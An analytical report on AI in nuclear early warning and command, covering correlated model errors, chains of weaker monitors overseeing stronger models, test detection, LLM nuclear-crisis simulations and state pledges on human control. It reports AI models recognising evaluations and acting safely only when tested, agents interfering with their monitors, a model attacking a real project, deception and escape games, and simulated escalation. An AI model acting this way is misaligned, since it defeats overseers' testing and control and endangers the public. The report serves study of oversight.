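similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with ten options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81 per cent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.1 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.47. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would, and one means they always agree.

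The researchers applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that similarity rose with ability. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

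Results from 2026 point the same way:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3 per cent of questions, far more than the average correlation between pairs would predict. This rests on only 22 questions out of 680.
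- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often buried it.

Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent. The studies of correlated errors show that buying models from two companies is not enough to make shared failures unlikely. These studies used exam questions, forecasts and computer code, so they can't show how often two missile-warning models would fail together. A radar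 would usually be a more independent check than a second model that reads the same satellite image.

### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

The monitor may also be less capable than the model it watches. For example, a military might check a newer model with an older one that it trusts after years of testing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap in capability using games in which one model tries to deceive and another tries to catch it.

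They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the checker has rating C and its opponent has rating D, the checker wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − C)/400))

A checker 400 points behind would win about one game in 11. The researchers gave each model separate ratings for checking and deceiving in each game. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, which they took from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

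From these lines they estimated how well a chain of oversight would work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the model that people want to control. Every step has to succeed. The estimates below are for a target 400 points above the first checker in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | The checker's task | Estimated success |
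|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

Whether a longer chain helps depends on how much the task favours the checker. The table below applies the Elo formula to the same 400-point gap, assuming skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The left column shows the checker's advantage, in rating points, over an opponent of equal general ability.

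| Checker's built-in advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Each extra AI monitor in a chain is mainly another chance to fail unless checking has a built-in advantage over deceiving. A chain can help where checking is much easier, as when a small program checks a proof that a far more capable model wrote.

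The estimates are limited because the researchers told the models to deceive, the games were simple, and the steps in a real chain might not be independent. The result for hidden flaws may also be too pessimistic. In the games, even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest checkers. Stronger attackers did better because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the flaws better.

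Most faults in a warning system are accidents, so these games have little bearing on a model that sorts satellite images. They are more relevant to a language model that drafts an intelligence assessment or writes software for a warning computer, because a weaker reviewer, human or AI, then has to find what is wrong with persuasive work.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

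| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five leading models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right on all 16 tries. If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions.

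Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking again and taking the majority answer could correct many of the other errors, but not these. Using a different model might not help either, because in one group 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

Mistakes in reading images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which matters for a system that reads satellite pictures. Longer reasoning did little to prevent them, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all 16 tries by only 3 percentage points in vision, compared with 42 in mathematics and similar tasks.

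The leading models almost always got at least one of the 16 tries right. That is enough when somebody can recognise the right answer and discard the rest, but it does not meet the "never" half of the always/never requirement, because a single wrong answer at the wrong moment could contribute to a launch.

The number of events a model must judge also matters. American duty officers held 1,622 conferences about warning data in 1979. A model that judged 99.9 per cent of such events correctly would still misjudge one or two a year. To have a 99 per cent chance of making no mistakes in ten such years, it could misjudge no more than about one event in 1.6 million. Other checks would probably catch a mistake before it led to a launch, unless they failed for the same reason.

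The researchers chose exam questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam does not measure how often a missile-warning model would fail. People were right 91 per cent of the time on the questions they tried from the final set. The results show that a high score on single tries can hide errors that repeat, but not that officers would be more reliable than AI.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

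Counting errors in tests shows how reliable a model is only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model would take a dangerous action in one real case in 100, but detects nine tests in ten and always acts safely in those. Testers would see the dangerous action only once in 1,000 trials. If the model detected every test, they would never see the action, however many trials they ran.

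Laboratories and government testers now report signs that AI models recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's replay of a cybersecurity test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. The lower rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations. OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its agents interfered with the systems that monitor them.

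These findings concern general-purpose language models. A program that only sorts infrared images cannot reason in the same way about why it is receiving them. A language model that advised commanders could reason that no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so anything that looks like one is probably an exercise or a fault. That conclusion would usually be correct, but it would make the model's behaviour in exercises a poor guide to its behaviour in a war.

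Rahman's planted violations would fail for the same reason, since they work only if the monitor can't tell which violations are planted. One advantage of AI over people is that engineers can feed a false attack to a copy of the model disconnected from the live system, without alarming any officers. They would have to keep the false data out of that system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

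Tests can also mislead if they leave out a condition that matters in use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found an example when he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell when this happened.

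At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. According to the main text, Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war twice. Some footnotes, however, say that GPT-5.2 chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear action, which could be as little as a threat, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

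When the scenario had no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it far more cautious than it was.

Payne cites two 2024 studies as background. In one, several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, language models acted more aggressively than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

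The simulation can't show what these models would recommend in a real crisis. The countries were fictional, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The games had winners, which may have rewarded aggression. No people played the same scenarios for comparison, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all the change. All three models are now old. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, although Lowther and McGiffin have proposed giving that role to some kind of AI.

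The results matter more for decision support. A president with less than ten minutes to choose could rely heavily on a model's list of options, and a list without concessions would narrow the choice before any person had approved anything. Testers could check for this by giving a model the same crisis with and without a deadline and comparing which options it left out.

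## Can states show one another that people remain in control?

A military can test its own models for a habit such as leaving out every concession, but a rival government can't test them. The rival has to use public statements and intelligence to judge whether people still control that military's weapons. A wrong guess could be dangerous. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that fear of falling behind may push a state to automate more of its own nuclear forces or to plan on launching before an attack lands.

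### What each state has promised

The Arms Control Association quotes statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. The wording varies a good deal:

| Statement | Key words | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The steps before and after the decision |
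| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defence law, fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | The steps after the decision |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | The weapons |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
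| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" | The steps before and after the decision |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | human judgment plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Unspecified |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

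The American report of 2026 drops the phrase "all actions critical to" from the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. This could strengthen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical. It could also weaken the promise, because one person anywhere in the warning process might count as the human in the loop for "informing" a decision.

In its white paper, China says human control is meant to prevent "unauthorized actions". Like the American always/never requirement, this wording does not clearly cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, which is not quite a promise about its own weapons. However, it endorsed a 2024 document from a South Korean summit on military AI that repeats the "informing and executing" wording.

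Russia's phrase can be read the most broadly. A leader who switches on Perimeter's automatic mode has arguably exercised a decisive judgment, even if nobody makes another decision after that. Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

That objection suits Russia, but it has some merit. Su and colleagues find that governments may disagree on whether "human control" means a human in the loop or a human on the loop. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces. A joint promise about such systems might therefore cover more American equipment than Chinese.

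### The decision, or the steps around it

Three invented arrangements show how much depends on the wording:

| Arrangement | Pledge to control the decision | Pledge of human action in execution | Pledge to control informing and executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software declares an attack, nobody checks it against the sensors, and the president orders a launch | Permitted | Permitted | Ruled out |
| The president orders a launch, and computers relay the order and fire the missiles without crews | Permitted | Ruled out | Ruled out |
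| The president switches on an automatic mode, and computers launch later if set conditions are met | Arguable | Probably ruled out | Ruled out |

The first arrangement is the most worrying because it could look like normal practice. The president would still make the decision, but a false alarm would reach him without the comparison that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. A state could keep a pledge that covered only the decision and still remove every officer from its warning centres.

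Such a pledge still has some value. It rules out letting a machine start a nuclear war without any human choice, and it is the only wording in the table that the United States and China have adopted together.

The wider 2022 pledge still lets each government decide which actions are "critical", and according to Su and colleagues, no state has fully specified which actions it means.

### The UN resolution

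On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. The resolution "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons have been eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. States may also choose to tell international forums how they carry out these policies, provided this does not harm national security. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, despite the word "demands".

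The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every state with nuclear weapons opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained.

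France and Britain voted against a text that quoted their "informing and executing" policy. The resolution's preamble attributes that policy only to them, although the United States had joined them in stating it in the 2022 paper. It attributes to the United States and China the narrower pledge about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The reasons for the opposition are only partly clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", but the American delegation was explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which a committee of the Assembly had approved by 166 votes to five.

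The same worry may explain the American vote on the nuclear text, but it does not explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution in committee. They probably objected to something specific to the nuclear text. They may have objected to its scope, since it covers whole command systems and not just critical actions, or to its opening statement that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of deterrence.

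ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step, still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. RSIS sees more value in it as a platform for further talks. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, so governments that voted against the resolution will have to keep explaining their position.

### Two treaty conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire such weapons. The American and Russian reports of 2026 were written for one of the treaty's regular review conferences, but that conference did not turn the pledges into common rules. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that there were still no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human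 control into practice.

A newer treaty, in force since 2021, prohibits nuclear weapons altogether. On 4 December 2026 its 75 member states ended their review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### An overdue directive

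In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the pledge the United States had made a month earlier.

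The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop would meet that definition. The nuclear pledge requires a person in the loop, so a program could satisfy the memorandum and still break the pledge.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the directive from which "in the loop" gets its usual meaning. If the new version required operators to do less before a weapon fires, other governments could not tell whether the nuclear pledge had also changed.

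In a June letter, the US senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the dangers to American troops. The revision was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, whose contents rivals could not cite as reassurance.

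Congress may set some limits. A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Why missiles are easier to count

Even a precise pledge would leave a rival wondering whether the state had kept it. For decades, governments have been able to check one another's missile numbers with satellites and inspectors because a silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build.

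Suppose a state declares 400 silos and secretly breaks the rules at 40 of them. Inspectors who visit 20 silos at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If all 20 are in order, that is good evidence about the other 380, because the state could not rebuild them overnight.

The same sample would reveal much less about software. Engineers could copy a different program onto every launch computer after the inspectors left and restore the approved one before the next visit. Finding the approved program on 20 computers one day would therefore be weak evidence that the same computers were running it the next. A state would also have less to hide, because one altered program in a command post could automate a whole force, whereas it would need to hide dozens of missiles to gain much over a rival with hundreds.

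A digital fingerprint could help a little. This is a short number calculated from a program's entire contents, and almost any change to the program produces a different number. Inspectors could compare a computer's fingerprint with one the state had declared, without reading the secret code. A match would show that the computer had the declared program, but not what the program did, whether that computer was the one connected to the missiles, or whether somebody would replace the program the next day.

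Secrecy is a harder obstacle. To confirm that no order can reach the missiles without a person's involvement, inspectors would have to trace every route from the command posts to the weapons, including those reserved for use after the leaders have been killed. An attacker planning a decapitation strike would want the same information. The states that most fear such a strike therefore have the strongest reason to keep inspectors out, as well as to automate.

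A demonstration avoids exposing the whole system, but it shows only the part on display. Russia could invite American officers to watch a crew turn its keys in Perimeter's automated mode and reveal nothing about the automatic mode. A state can more easily prove that it has an automatic launch system, by running a test in view of foreign satellites, than prove that it has none.

### What would a cheat do?

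A measure builds trust only if honest states are more likely to accept it than dishonest ones. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival keeps people in control. If 95 per cent of honest states and 90 per cent of dishonest ones would sign a general pledge, the rival's signature raises that estimate only to 81 per cent. If 80 per cent of honest states but only 20 per cent of dishonest ones would accept a more demanding measure, the rival's acceptance raises the estimate from 80 to 94 per cent.

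The cheat in question automates in secret, perhaps as insurance against decapitation. A state that wanted automation to frighten its rivals would announce it.

**Agreed definitions** would make cheating riskier, because a leaked document could then show a clear breach rather than a different reading of a vague phrase. A state could still sign them and ignore them. An honest state needs definitions more than a cheating one does, because its rivals can't otherwise tell what it has promised. Su and colleagues suggest starting with the specific features of AI systems that nuclear-armed states find destabilising, which might be easier to agree on than a general meaning of "human control".

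States could exchange descriptions of their procedures for controlling nuclear weapons, building on what some already publish. India, for example, has disclosed that only a political council can authorize nuclear use and that an executive council advises it. A state that wanted to deceive others could describe its peacetime procedure truthfully and leave out the wartime one. An honest state could give enough detail for rivals to compare with what they observe during exercises. Such detail is hard to fake because the invented details have to be consistent with one another, but too much of it would help an attacker.

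**Reviews with published summaries** would let each state examine its own system, as in an American fail-safe review. Outsiders could not check the summary, so a state could hide problems by publishing a clean one. An honest state could make its summary more believable by choosing independent reviewers and publishing their dissents. Even if no rival believed the summary, the review could find automation that leaders never intended, such as a model that had gradually come to perform a task nobody thought critical.

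Crisis links, such as a direct telephone line between leaders, provide no evidence about who or what controls the weapons. They help in a false alarm because honest states and cheats both want to avoid an accidental war. But a leader who had deliberately launched an attack might also call to say it was a mistake, so the listener would still need sensor data. The call would also be useless if nobody at the other end could stop the launch.

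**Limits on particular functions** could forbid software to send a launch order or declare an attack unless a person confirms it. A cheating state could break such a rule as easily as a general pledge, because the evidence would still be inside its computers. The rule would give an honest state's engineers a clear standard, but it would do little to convince other states that the state was complying.

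Inspectors could more easily check a physical limit, such as a rule that warheads be stored away from missiles. A faulty or secretly automated order could not then start a nuclear attack until crews had fitted the warheads. A state that cheated would have to hide armed missiles, which inspectors know how to look for. But a state that complied could no longer retaliate within minutes, and an enemy might bomb its storage sites first.

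Some states may be moving in the opposite direction. Su and colleagues cite analysts who think India is working toward the ability to launch on warning, partly because its newer missiles travel in canisters that let crews attach the warheads in advance.
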